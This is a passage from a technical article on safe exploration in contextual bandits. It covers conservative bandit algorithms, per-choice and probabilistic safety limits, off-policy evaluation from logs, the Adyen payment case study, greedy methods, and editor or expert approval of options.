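where $K$ is the number of new options and $L$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits. The first term is what ordinary UCB pays, and the second is the price of the limit. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the second term, and so does doubling the number of options. Wu and colleagues also prove that the price is close to unavoidable: for any algorithm that respects the limit, there is some set of options on which its regret is at least of the order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$.

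This loss affects users as well as the company, because it comes from visits where someone received the baseline when a better option was available. A very small $\alpha$ protects users from bad new options but also delays their access to good ones.

### From separate options to features

Conservative UCB ignores context and treats each option as unrelated to the rest. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the limit to systems that describe each pairing of a user and an option by a list of features, such as an article's topic and how often the reader opens that topic. They assume the expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights that are the same for all users. The algorithm can then use one reader's response to a sports story to estimate the rewards of other sports stories.

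The safety test changes accordingly. The algorithm keeps a confidence set, which contains all the weights that fit the results so far. Before it shows a proposed option, it looks for the weights in that set that make its own record, including the new choice, look worst. It shows the option only if the record passes even then. With $C_t$ for the confidence set, $z$ for the summed features of all earlier exploratory choices, $\phi$ for the features of the proposed one and $r_i$ for the baseline's expected reward at visit $i$, the test is

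$$\min_{\theta \in C_t} \langle \theta,\, z + \phi \rangle + \sum_{i \in \text{baseline visits}} r_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i.$$

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the regret caused by the limit stops growing after a while, but the total can still be enormous. Their proof puts a ceiling on the number of times the algorithm returns to the baseline, and this ceiling grows with the square of the number of features. With ten features, the numbers from the earlier example, and the noise and scale terms set to 1, the ceiling is hundreds of millions of visits. The algorithm should return to the baseline far less often in practice, but a company can't use the ceiling to plan.

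In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues found that the earlier algorithms are far more cautious than the limit requires. They simulated a version of the conservative bandit that was given its exact budget, which no real system can have, and its regret was almost the same as that of UCB with no limit. The version that had to estimate its budget had much higher regret. Most of the added regret therefore came from loose estimates of how past choices had gone.

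Their algorithm, CLUCB2, makes two changes. It values past exploratory choices by their actual rewards, minus a margin for luck. Unlike the margin in the older algorithms, which is roughly ten times as large in a model with 100 features, this one doesn't grow with the number of features. And when the proposed option fails the test, CLUCB2 picks the most promising option that passes, while the older algorithms go back to the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues could prove only the same order of regret as for the older algorithms, but CLUCB2 did better in their experiments.

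They also relax the limit so that it applies only at checkpoints, since a manager may look at the results every few days. As checkpoints become rarer, the regret gets closer to that of an unrestricted bandit. This is worse for some users than for the manager, because failures can cluster between checkpoints. With 100,000 visits between checkpoints, the earlier example allows 5,000 failures, all of which may fall within the first hour.

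### Beyond weighted sums

Many rewards aren't weighted sums. A joke may please one reader at noon and annoy the same reader after a bereavement. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, replace the weighted sum with any prediction model that learns as results arrive, such as a neural network. Such models don't come with reliable ranges for each option, so the algorithm explores at random, and less often when an option looks worse. With $\hat y_a$ for the predicted cost of option $a$ and $\hat y_{\min}$ for the lowest prediction, each option other than the best-looking one has the probability

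$$p_a = \frac{1}{K + \gamma(\hat y_a - \hat y_{\min})}.$$

With ten options and $\gamma$ at 1,000, an option that looks worse by 0.02 gets a 3.3% probability, and one that looks worse by 0.2 gets 0.5%. The algorithm draws an option, checks whether its predicted total cost plus a safety margin stays within the limit, and uses the baseline instead if it doesn't. A company that wants to reuse the logs has to record the propensities after this check, because the check transfers the probability of every rejected option to the baseline.

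| Algorithm | What it assumes about rewards | Extra regret due to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB (Wu and colleagues) | Separate options, no context | Grows with the logarithm of the number of visits |
| CLUCB (Kazerouni and colleagues) | Weighted sum of features | Stops growing, but rises steeply with the number of features |
| CLUCB2 (Garcelon and colleagues) | Weighted sum of features | Same order as CLUCB, smaller in tests |
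| C-SquareCB (Deb and colleagues) | Any pattern the prediction model can learn | Grows with the logarithm of the number of visits |

Deb and colleagues require the total cost to be at most $(1+\alpha)$ times the baseline's. Limiting cost instead of reward changes more than the sign, because the same $\alpha$ can allow a very different drop in success. Suppose the baseline succeeds for 10% of users, and count each failure as a cost of 1. The baseline's cost is then 0.90 per user, and a 5% tolerance sets the limit at 0.945. Success may therefore fall from 10% to 5.5%, whereas the limit on reward allows a fall only to 9.5%.

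The opposite is true for rare harms. If 1% of users complain about the baseline, a 5% tolerance allows a complaint rate of 1.05%. With no data on an untried option, the algorithm has to allow for the possibility that every user might complain about it, so it needs nearly 2,000 baseline choices for each time it shows that option. Whoever sets the limit has to decide which quantity the percentage applies to, and that decision can matter more than the value of $\alpha$.

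Deb and colleagues tested their algorithms on public classification datasets, with each possible label as an option. The algorithms had lower regret than the linear version and kept to the limit. But the baseline always gave the same label, and it's easier to stay close to a baseline like that than to one that a company has improved for years.

### Limits on every single choice

These limits apply to a running total, so good results for some users can offset failures with others. A stricter limit applies to each choice separately. In the earlier example, every option shown would need an expected success rate of at least 9.5%. An untried option's lowest plausible rate is zero, so the algorithm could never show it or learn anything about it.

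In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) describe an algorithm that starts with actions that are safe whatever the unknown facts turn out to be, then explores outwards from them. Their motivating example is a power grid, where an operator who adjusts prices to manage demand must never overload the grid.

As a simplified example, suppose a health app decides how many reminders to send each week. Each reminder adds the same unknown amount to a user's irritation, which must not exceed 4 points. The developers know only that this amount is at most 2 points.

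The app can safely start with up to two reminders, since they add 4 points at worst. It chooses at random within that range to learn how irritating reminders are. Suppose the results show that each one adds between 0.5 and 1 point. Four reminders would then add at most 4 points, so the app can safely try three or four. If the true figure is 0.8, five would also be safe, but the app can't try five until its estimate is precise enough to show this.

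The full method has many unknown numbers instead of one. The algorithm never observes the constrained quantity directly, but infers it from the observed losses, which depend on the same unknown numbers. In each round, it allows only the actions that would be safe under every set of numbers in its confidence set, and from these it chooses the one that could have the lowest loss.

The regret depends on how far the best safe action is from the limit. If it is some distance inside the limit, and the algorithm knows that distance, regret grows with about $\sqrt{T}$, as for an ordinary linear bandit. If it is exactly on the limit, the guarantee weakens to $T^{2/3}$, because the algorithm needs very precise estimates before it may choose actions close to the limit. In the reminder example, the algorithm can easily reach the best number of reminders if that number is three, but will take longer if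 it is five.

The method relies on small steps giving information about larger ones. If users' irritation rises slowly over the first four reminders but the fifth makes them delete the app, the early results are misleading. Many products also have no small steps. For example, showing a true headline gives the system no information about whether an unrelated headline is false.

Other work sets a minimum reward for each choice. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) does this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits* (Takemura, 2023) considers systems that choose several things at once, and requires each round's selection to be not much worse than the baseline's. Choosing several things makes it possible to explore under such a limit. If a page shows twenty stories and the limit applies to the whole page, the site can fill nineteen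 places with baseline stories and try an unknown story in the twentieth. Visitors then share the risk equally, instead of one in twenty taking all of it.

### Expected costs and costs that occur

A limit on expected reward or cost applies to an average over possible outcomes, and actual results can differ from that average. For a running total, the difference becomes proportionally smaller over time. In the earlier example, the number of successes after a million users would typically differ from the expected 95,000 by only about 300. But after the first nineteen baseline choices, there is a 14% chance of no successes, even though the expected total meets the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) therefore applies the limit to the rewards that actually occur. To do this, it assumes that the baseline gives a known, constant reward.

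For a single person the difference doesn't fade. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, a paper from August 2026, study treatments where a larger dose increases the benefit, the side effects and the unpredictability of both. The usual rule keeps the expected cost $\mathbb{E}[C_t]$ below a threshold $\tau$. Dragazis and Pacchiano instead require that

$$P(C_t \le \tau) \ge 1-\delta,$$

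so that the cost to this patient, on this occasion, stays below the threshold with high probability. If the effect is proportional to the dose $x$, with $c$ for the expected cost of a full dose and $\kappa$ for the size of the random variation, their rule is satisfied when

$$x\left(c + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau.$$

Take a patient with an expected cost of 0.4 at the full dose, a variation of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5. A limit on expected cost allows the full dose, since 0.4 is below 0.5. If the variation follows a bell curve, the actual cost exceeds the threshold 31% of the time. With $\delta$ at 0.01, the stricter rule allows only about half the dose, and the cost then exceeds the threshold for roughly one patient in 800. (The rule does better than the required one in 100 because it has to work for other kinds of variation too.)

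The value of $c$ isn't known beforehand, so the algorithm uses the highest value that fits the evidence. It can start without a list of safe treatments because a dose of zero is always safe in this model. Many products have no option that is always safe. For example, not replying may be one of the worst things a chatbot can do when someone describes chest pain.

In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm exceeded the threshold 0.02% of the time, while one that limited only expected cost exceeded it between 13% and 24% of the time, depending on the threshold. The gap is large partly because the second algorithm was not designed to prevent individual breaches. Dragazis and Pacchiano also ran their algorithm on NASA data about ageing batteries, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the cost, but they leave testing on patients to future work.

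Their algorithm's regret grows with about $d\sqrt{T}$ for $d$ features, the same as for ordinary linear bandits, but they measure it against the best policy that obeys the same stricter limit. The patient in the example who gets half a dose also gets half the benefit, and none of that loss counts as regret. Amani and colleagues likewise compare their algorithm with the best safe action. Regret figures for these algorithms therefore show how fast they learn but leave out any benefit lost because of the limit.

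The choice of the probability $\delta$ should also account for the number of users. In a product with a million users, a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold for each user allows 10,000 breaches.

### When nobody knows the baseline well

The first versions of these algorithms assume that the company knows how well its baseline performs. Kazerouni and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the baseline is the company's own strategy and has produced plenty of data. A new product lacks that data. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019) handles this case by estimating the baseline's reward as well as the algorithm's. It then compares the lowest plausible reward of the algorithm's choices with the highest plausible reward of the baseline.

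Wu and colleagues found that, in theory, not knowing the baseline leaves the regret of the same order. But the cautious comparison can count an option as a loss even when it is no worse than the baseline, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*. Suppose a new option is identical to the baseline, and the evidence puts the success rate of both between 8% and 12%. The usual test assumes 8% for the option and 12% for the baseline. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, it calculates $0.08 - 0.95 \times 0.12 = -0.034$ and counts the option as a loss. Yet two identical options can't have different success rates. If both are at 8%, which is the worst case for the pair, the option is ahead of the limit by $0.05 \times 0.08 = 0.004$.

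Cheng's algorithm estimates the difference between the two directly, so shared errors cancel out. It can also recalculate the whole record whenever new evidence arrives. In a simulation with 20 earlier observations and 200 rounds, the usual test sent the algorithm back to the baseline in 88.2% of rounds. Estimating the difference reduced this to 19.4%, and recalculating the record reduced it to 0.5%.

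Those 20 observations covered a variety of options. When they came only from the baseline instead, as they would at a company that had never explored, estimating the difference barely helped, and the algorithm still went back to the baseline in 91.8% of rounds. Recalculation reduced that to 12.1%. With this kind of history, an unrestricted bandit broke the limit in 16.4% of the simulated runs, while Cheng's algorithm never did. The simulation was small and matched the algorithm's assumptions exactly. Cheng says it doesn't establish how the method would handle changing conditions, more complicated rewards or live retail traffic.

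Another response is to collect evidence without new trials. The Safe Exploration Algorithm, for example, uses logged data to decide when a new policy is good enough to replace the old one.

Better estimates don't help if the baseline itself is bad, because a guarantee of 95% of a poor service's performance still allows a slightly worse service. A fixed threshold, like the 4 points of irritation or the toxicity limit, avoids this problem, but somebody has to justify it without pointing to what the company already does.

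### When conditions change or results come late

Most of these proofs assume that an option's average reward, for a given context, stays the same. In deployed systems it can change, because news stories go stale and software breaks. Wu and colleagues also analyse a version in which the rewards of the new options can change in any way, even as if an opponent had chosen them. The limit still holds, but the extra regret grows with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. In the earlier example, that factor rises from 200 to 40,000. They don't know whether this much extra regret is unavoidable. Even this version assumes that the baseline's reward is fixed, which a news site can't guarantee.

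A limit on a running total has a further weakness when conditions change, because earlier successes can offset later failures. Suppose the limit requires a 9.5% success rate, and a new checkout page succeeds for 12% of its first 100,000 visitors. The total is now 2,500 successes above the minimum. If a fault then stops the page from working, about 26,000 more visitors could receive it before the overall success rate falls to 9.5%.

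A company can reduce this risk by calculating the limit over only the last hour or day, so that old credit expires. The algorithm then has to be more cautious, because a short window contains less evidence. The company can also keep some visitors on the baseline for comparison, though they miss any improvement.

Late results are a manageable problem, at least for delays of minutes. Conservative UCB's test values each past choice at the lowest plausible average for that option, so it doesn't need the result of that particular choice. A missing result slows the learning but doesn't break the limit, so long as the results that have arrived are typical. MSN helps to ensure that they are by holding every record for the same period. CLUCB2, by contrast, adds up the rewards received, so a company using it would have to count a pending result as zero.

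However, trials must be counted against the budget before the next update. If fifty servers each hold a copy of a 100-trial budget and their counts aren't combined until the update, they may run 5,000 trials in total. Either the servers must report their choices immediately, or each must have its own share of the budget.

None of this is enough when delays last months. An algorithm that chooses study plans for students has to make its next choice before the exam results arrive, so it has to use a quicker measure, such as completed exercises. The guarantee then covers completed exercises, not what the students learned.

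### Harm that the numbers leave out

Every guarantee described so far is about a number that the system records. Suppose a false headline draws clicks from 12% of readers, while the baseline draws 10%. A conservative bandit that measures reward in clicks counts the false headline as an improvement. Each time the site shows it, the budget grows by $0.12 - 0.095 = 0.025$, so about four showings add enough to the budget for one trial of an unknown option.

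Designers can also record the harm separately and limit it too. The algorithms of Amani and colleagues and of Dragazis and Pacchiano do this by improving one quantity while keeping another within a limit. A news site could count corrections or complaints, and a chatbot's operator could have reviewers rate a sample of its replies. This works for harms that somebody has thought of, that are common enough to measure, and that show up soon.

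Rare harms are much harder to rule out. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that a new reply style seriously misleads fewer than one user in 10,000. Even if nothing goes wrong, it must first try the style on about 30,000 users. An algorithm that requires this evidence in advance will never try the style, but allowing the trials exposes all those users before anyone knows whether the harm rate is below the limit.

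A system can avoid harmful options without first trying them only if it uses knowledge from outside the trials. That knowledge might come from a tested model of how the harm arises, experience with similar options, or an expert whom the system consults when it is uncertain.

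## The case for learning from logs before touching users

A running product's log of what was shown, to whom and with what result is one source of knowledge from outside the trials. Supporters of the third view want a new policy to perform well on that log before it is used on anyone. Its bad choices on recorded data don't affect users, because nobody receives them. But a different policy made the choices in the log, so many rows record the result of showing a visitor something the new policy would not have picked.

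### Scoring a policy on another policy's log

Suppose the news site wants to know how many clicks a new policy would draw. Averaging clicks over all rows in the log measures how well the old policy did, not the new one. Averaging only the rows where the two policies agree doesn't work either. If the old policy usually showed sports headlines to sports fans, most of the rows with a sports headline come from fans, so the headline seems more popular than it would be among all readers.

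Inverse propensity scoring keeps the rows where the policies agree but divides each reward by its propensity. If the old policy had a one-in-fifty chance of showing headline 4 to a certain kind of visitor, each such visitor who got it stands in for fifty. With $x_t$, $a_t$, $r_t$ and $p_t$ for the context, option, reward and propensity in row $t$, the estimate for a policy $\pi$ from $N$ rows is

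$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,\frac{r_t}{p_t}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the new policy would have picked the logged option and 0 otherwise.

To see why this works, take one visitor. Let $\mu$ be the average reward of the option the new policy would choose for her, and $p$ the probability that the old policy shows it. The row agrees with probability $p$ and then contributes $\mu/p$ on average. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The expected contribution is

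$$p \times \frac{\mu}{p} + (1-p)\times 0 = \mu.$$

The propensity $p$ cancels, so the estimate is right on average no matter which policy collected the log, as long as $p$ is above zero and the log records it correctly.

### One click that counts fifty times

This example uses five log rows from the site with ten headlines, where epsilon-greedy showed the current best headline with probability 0.82 and each of the others with probability 0.02. The new policy would show headline 4 on phones and headline 1 on laptops.

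| Device | Headline shown | Propensity | Click | New policy's choice | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1 | 0.82 | Yes | 1 | 1.22 |
| Laptop | 1 | 0.82 | No | 1 | 0 |
| Phone | 4 | 0.02 | Yes | 4 | 50 |
| Phone | 1 | 0.82 | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Phone | 7 | 0.02 | No | 4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 51.22, which gives an estimate of 10.24 clicks per visitor, although no visitor can click more than once. If the third visitor hadn't clicked, the estimate would have been 0.24. The formula is right on average over many logs, but the estimate from a single small log can be far off.

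Estimates from logs become more precise only slowly as the log grows. Suppose a policy would show headline 4 to everyone, and its true click rate is 5%. In a log of 1,000 rows, the site should expect one click on that headline. There is a 37% chance of no clicks, which gives an estimate of zero, a 37% chance of one click, which gives 5%, and a 26% chance of two or more, which gives 10% or higher. With a million rows, the margin of error falls to about 0.3 percentage points either way. Showing the headline directly to about 19,000 people would give the same precision, because the million-row log contains only about 20,000 random showings of it.

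A policy that mostly makes the same choices as the old one is much easier to evaluate from logs, since each of its rows gets a weight of only 1.22. Logs therefore work best for evaluating small changes.

Statisticians have several ways to reduce the variance. One is to divide by the total of the weights instead of the number of rows, which brings the five-row estimate down to 0.98. That value is possible, but it still depends almost entirely on one click. Another, the doubly robust estimator, starts from a model's predictions and uses the log to correct them. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) brings these methods into one framework and derives the correction with the least variance.

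### Many policies from one log

An A/B test of a policy uses only the visitors assigned to that policy. A site can reuse a randomised log to evaluate each new candidate policy, including policies nobody had thought of when the site collected the data.

Agarwal and colleagues give a bound that shows how much this saves. With $M$ policies, $N$ rows, rewards between 0 and 1, and $p_{\min}$ for the smallest propensity of any option, all $M$ estimates are accurate at once, with probability $1-\delta$, to within about

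$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{p_{\min}N}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}},$$

where $C$ is a small constant. If the site split the same visitors among $M$ live tests, the error could be as large as

$$C\sqrt{\frac{M}{N}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}}.$$

Going from 10 policies to 1,000, with $\delta$ at 0.05, widens the first margin by 37% and multiplies the second by nearly 14. The comparison also depends on the smallest propensity. In the headline example $1/p_{\min}$ is 50, so if we ignore the constants, the log gives a smaller margin than separate live tests only when the site has more than about 50 policies to compare. An A/B test is better for comparing just two policies.

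Complex, the smaller of the two news sites that used Microsoft's bandit service, collected its first data with a simple epsilon-greedy policy. The logged data then led to a different exploration algorithm, a new learning rate and a better choice of features, without another live experiment.

The method depends heavily on accurate logs, so a company that relies on them to protect users has to check them first. Agarwal and colleagues took a day of MSN data and overrode 10% of the logged choices, as an editor might. A policy's estimated performance in training then differed from its performance on test data by a factor of three. When they included the identity of the chosen option among the facts about the visitor, the two differed by a factor of 8.7. With correct data, the difference stayed within 5%.

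### Releasing a policy only when the log supports it

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, turn off-policy evaluation into a safety gate. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) keeps two policies, a deployed one that serves users and a new one that only learns. At the start both are copies of the baseline. After each visit the algorithm takes four steps:

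1. It records the context, the option shown, the reward and the propensity.
2. It adjusts the new policy to favour options that earned a reward, with each reward divided by its propensity.
3. It estimates from the log how both policies would perform, with a margin of error for each.
4. If the low end of the new policy's range is at least as high as the high end of the deployed policy's range, the new policy takes over. Otherwise nothing changes for users.

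With $\hat\sigma^2$ for the variance of the rows' contributions after $t$ visits, and $b$ for the largest contribution that one row could make, the margin is

$$\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{t-1}}.$$

Suppose 4% of visitors click under the deployed policy, and 5% would click under a new policy that always shows headline 4. With propensities of 0.02 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the ranges typically separate after about 390,000 visits. Until then, everyone stays on the old policy, including people who would have preferred headline 4.

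SEA explores only through these releases. Once a new policy is deployed, it takes actions that the old one rarely took, so the log begins to cover them. Conservative bandits let a company accept a fixed loss relative to the baseline, while SEA aims for no loss.

Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given time the algorithm avoids releasing a worse policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90% in their experiments. This guarantee covers each point in time separately, and the algorithm checks after every visit, so the chance of at least one mistake in a long run could be higher than 10%. The algorithm also scores the new policy on the same rows the policy learned from, which tends to overstate its performance. A company could avoid that by keeping part of the log for scoring only. In the experiments, however, no run released a worse policy.

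Jagerman and colleagues ran those experiments without real users. They turned labelled datasets into bandit problems that rewarded choosing the right label, and they simulated clicks on ranked search results. In some tests they made the feedback almost random, so that a right label earned a reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%. With this feedback, on a collection of news articles with 53 labels, epsilon-greedy earned 1,362 fewer rewards than the baseline over 100,000 rounds, while SEA earned 707 more. But this was the only classification test in which an ordinary online method did significantly worse than the baseline. All the methods started from the baseline's weights, which seems to have protected them.

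The ranking tests show the drawback of this caution. The table gives the final quality of the rankings when clicks were almost random. Quality is scored from 0 to 1, and rankings score higher when relevant documents are near the top.

| Dataset | Ranker that learned directly from live clicks | SEA |
|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Yahoo Webscope | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Istella-s | 0.60 | 0.64 |

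On Istella-s, where nearly 90% of the documents were irrelevant, the online ranker fell below the baseline early on and had not made up the loss after ten million rounds. SEA correctly released nothing. It also held back on the other two datasets, where releasing its new rankings would have given the simulated users better results. When the clicks were less noisy, SEA's final rankings were about as good as the online ranker's.

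Jagerman and colleagues also tried a version without margins of error, which releases the new policy as soon as its estimated performance is higher than the current policy's. This is close to what many companies do when they test a model on held-out data and then deploy it. This version generally learned faster than SEA, and they found it just as safe in practice. Either the margins are wider than necessary, or these tests were too easy to show their benefit.

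### Limiting how far the new policy moves

Search engines make off-policy evaluation harder because users mostly click what they see first. A good document in ninth place may get no clicks, so the log makes it look irrelevant. Researchers correct for this with a model of how people look at a page, but a guarantee based on such a model fails if people behave differently. Gupta offers two methods for training a new ranker so that it is no worse than the one in production. The simpler one relies on a model of clicking and maximises a cautious lower estimate of the ranker's quality. This caution matters most when clicks are scarce. The other, proximal ranking policy optimisation, needs no assumptions about user behaviour, and its guarantee is meant to hold even if users act like opponents. Both guarantees are mathematical, so they shouldn't be taken as results from real users.

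Kachuee and Lee, in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Contextual Bandit Exploration*, limit the change itself. They work on Amazon's Alexa, where a policy decides which skill should handle a spoken request, and they count any difference from the current policy as exploration. With $\pi_0$ for the current policy, their measure of similarity is

$$R(x) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid x) - \pi_0(a \mid x)\right|.$$

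If the current policy picks one music skill with probability 0.9 and another with 0.1, and the new policy would pick them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the similarity is 0.7. The company sets an allowed range of similarity for each subject, so that the handling of shopping requests changes very little while the handling of music requests may change a lot. Training penalises the policy whenever its similarity falls outside the range.

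Kachuee and Lee tested this offline on about 40 million logged choices from a production assistant, covering 27 subjects. They report that their method best balanced estimated reward against keeping to the limits. Staying close to the old policy also makes the estimates more reliable, for the reason shown in the five-row example. However, limiting how much a policy changes doesn't limit how harmful those changes can be. A policy that changes how only 1% of shopping requests are handled could still order the wrong item for all of them.

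### Options the log doesn't contain

No formula can recover the results of an option that nobody received. Suppose an editor adds an eleventh headline today. A policy that shows it to everyone would match no rows in yesterday's log, so inverse propensity scoring would estimate the policy's value as zero.

An estimate computed from logs gives a score of zero to any option that no user has ever seen. When rewards are clicks, zero is the worst possible score, so the error keeps an untested headline away from readers. But if the system counts harm, with −1 for a complaint and 0 for everything else, zero is a perfect score, and a safety gate based on it would approve the options that most need checking. A simple check is to add up the weights $1/p_t$ of the rows where the logged choice matches the new policy's, then divide by the total number of rows. The result should be about 1. If it is much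 less, the log doesn't cover what the new policy would do.

Occasionally a log shows the outcomes of actions the system didn't take. Microsoft's cloud service used to wait up to ten minutes for an unresponsive machine to recover, so its records also showed what would have happened had it waited only one minute, two minutes and so on. Agarwal and colleagues could use these records to estimate a 19% cut in wasted time before changing anything. Once the service switched to shorter waits, its records would no longer show whether a machine would have recovered later. Logs of headlines and chatbot replies almost never show how the alternatives would have performed.

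For most products, then, some users have to be the first to receive a new option. Learning from logs can reduce their number, though not to zero, and make better use of the data from them. The visitors in a randomised log were also part of an experiment.

### Who pays for a good log

Adyen, a payment processor, has measured what it loses by collecting better data. For each payment, a bandit chooses a technical adjustment that might get the bank to authorise it. Rules first remove any option that would break a contract or a card network's regulations, and a risk filter removes options linked to fraud. This typically leaves four options.

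Adyen was using epsilon-greedy, which picks uniformly at random when it explores. *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing* (Vangara and Egg, 2025) compared it in a live A/B test with SquareCB, which picks an option less often the worse it looks, using the same kind of formula as the algorithm of Deb and colleagues. Each version received 5% of traffic, and the main comparison ran for four weeks.

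The best version of SquareCB raised the number of authorised payments by 0.1%, which Vangara and Egg estimate would be 9 million more payments a year. The gain came from the exploratory payments, where SquareCB did 11% better because it rarely tried options that looked very unlikely to succeed. It did 0.33% worse on the remaining payments.

Adyen then trained the next generation of models on the two logs. In the epsilon-greedy log, 87.4% of payments had succeeded, compared with 93.5% in the SquareCB log, but the models trained on the SquareCB log performed 0.2% worse. Vangara and Egg attribute this to the shortage of failures in that log, since a model needs examples of bad choices to learn what makes them bad. The SquareCB log also covered the combinations of payment and option less evenly, so the two causes are hard to separate.

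Each failure missing from the data was a payment that went through. Uniform exploration gives the next model better data by letting more current payments fail, and Adyen's figures suggest that a company that cares only about the next few weeks will explore too narrowly to serve its own long-term interests. This trade-off may be less severe than it looks, because Adyen trained its models by ordinary supervised learning without weighting the rows by propensity, which Vangara and Egg plan to try next.

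A company can also design its logging policy, usually by mixing the production policy with a little uniform exploration. Zhu and Kveton show in *Safe Optimal Design with Applications in Off-Policy Learning* that this mixture is safe but generally wasteful. Their "water-filling" method gives the available traffic, bit by bit, to whichever option most needs exploring.

Suppose a site shows three headlines to 70%, 28% and 2% of visitors and can use a tenth of its traffic for exploration. Spreading that tenth evenly raises the third headline's share to 5.1%. Giving all of it to the third headline raises the share to 11.8%, which cuts the variance of its estimate by more than half. In both cases nine-tenths of the visits follow the production policy, so the guaranteed minimum is the same. But if the third headline turns out to be bad, the second approach shows it to every visitor in that tenth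 instead of a third of them.

### When varied users make exploration unnecessary

A greedy policy always picks the option that looks best for the current user, so it never gives someone an option that looks worse for the sake of later users. It can get stuck on an inferior option, but Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that differences between users can prevent this.

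They assume that an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of the user's features, with different weights for each option. Their condition, covariate diversity, concerns how the features $X$ vary. For some $\lambda_0$ above zero and for every direction $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. In words, however a flat cut through the origin divides the users in two, those on either side still vary in every feature. With two options, the current estimates make just such a cut, between the users for whom one option looks better and the users for whom the other does. Under the condition, both options keep receiving a varied group even when the estimates are wrong, and the results correct the estimates. Greedy choice then learns as fast, up to a constant, as the best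 bandit algorithms.

The condition is strict. It excludes any model that also allows one headline to be better than another by the same amount for everybody. In such a model, a run of bad luck can make the better headline look worse for every visitor, so nobody receives it again and the estimate never recovers. With more than two options, or without the condition, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy choice succeeds with some probability. When it fails, its losses may grow with every visit.

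*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes exactly when this happens if the list of possible reward patterns is finite. Greedy choice can get stuck if there is a "decoy", a false pattern in which an inferior option is the best and that option's predicted results are correct. Suppose headline A draws 5% and headline B draws 8%, but early bad luck suggests that B draws 3%. The site shows A, observes 5% as expected, and never collects the data that would correct its estimate for B. If no decoy exists, greedy choice succeeds, but so does almost any sensible algorithm. For example, if the site knew that the two rates add up to 13%, it could work out B's rate from the results for A.

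Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys usually exist when a system ignores context. When a system uses context, greedy choice works if the users are diverse and the rewards follow a simple formula such as a weighted sum, but it almost always fails if the only assumption is that similar users respond similarly. The chance of getting stuck can be very small, and in practice greedy choice often does well. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti and others in which it beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

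A greedy policy also limits what can be learned from its logs. It shows its chosen option with probability 1 and every other option with probability 0, so inverse propensity scoring can't use those logs to evaluate a policy that would choose differently.

A company usually can't tell in advance whether its users are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts without exploring and tests, as results arrive, whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If they aren't, it switches to a standard bandit algorithm. The test fails when some option has not reached a varied enough group of users. Bastani and colleagues note that the decision-maker can then either assign that option to random people or drop it on the evidence so far.

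## The case for human approval inside the system

On the fourth view, a responsible person should decide what a bandit may try before it tries it. A log has no results for a headline that nobody has seen, but an editor can read the headline and recognise that it is false. Ruling out a rare harm by trial can take tens of thousands of users, whereas a reviewer who spots the problem on the page exposes none. Approval works well for harms that a person can recognise in the option itself, but less well for those that appear only in how users react, so supporters usually combine it with small first releases and a quick way to reverse them.

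### Editors and the authorised option set

MSN's editors chose the stories that the news bandit of Agarwal and colleagues could show, typically a few tens of articles, and this list worked as an authorised option set. The editors could also lock the top slot, which they did for breaking news, for example.

It is safer to apply a lock before the bandit chooses, by reducing the slot's authorised options to the locked article, because a lock applied afterwards can corrupt the log. The locked article then has a propensity of 1. Similarly, if an editor withdraws two of ten headlines while epsilon-greedy is exploring with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, each remaining headline's chance of being shown at random rises from 0.02 to 0.025, and the log has to record the new figure.

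The Microsoft technical-support project used the same idea in a setting that changed more slowly. Existing systems and staff expertise reduced the possible answers to a manageable list, and the bandit chose from it. Agarwal and colleagues had no results to report yet, but they noted that good answers stayed good for a long time. An approved list of support answers therefore needs much less attention than a list of news stories.

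### Sending uncertain choices to an expert

An option that is fine for most users can still be wrong for one of them. Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, describe a contextual bandit that passes individual decisions to a human expert when it is too uncertain. At each visit it takes four steps:

1. It finds all the reward models that fit both the rewards so far and the expert's earlier choices.
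2. It proposes the option with the highest reward under the most favourable of these models, as UCB does.
3. It calculates the gap between the most and least favourable predictions for that option.
4. If the gap is smaller than a threshold $\Delta$, it shows the option and observes the reward. Otherwise the expert chooses, and the user receives the expert's choice.

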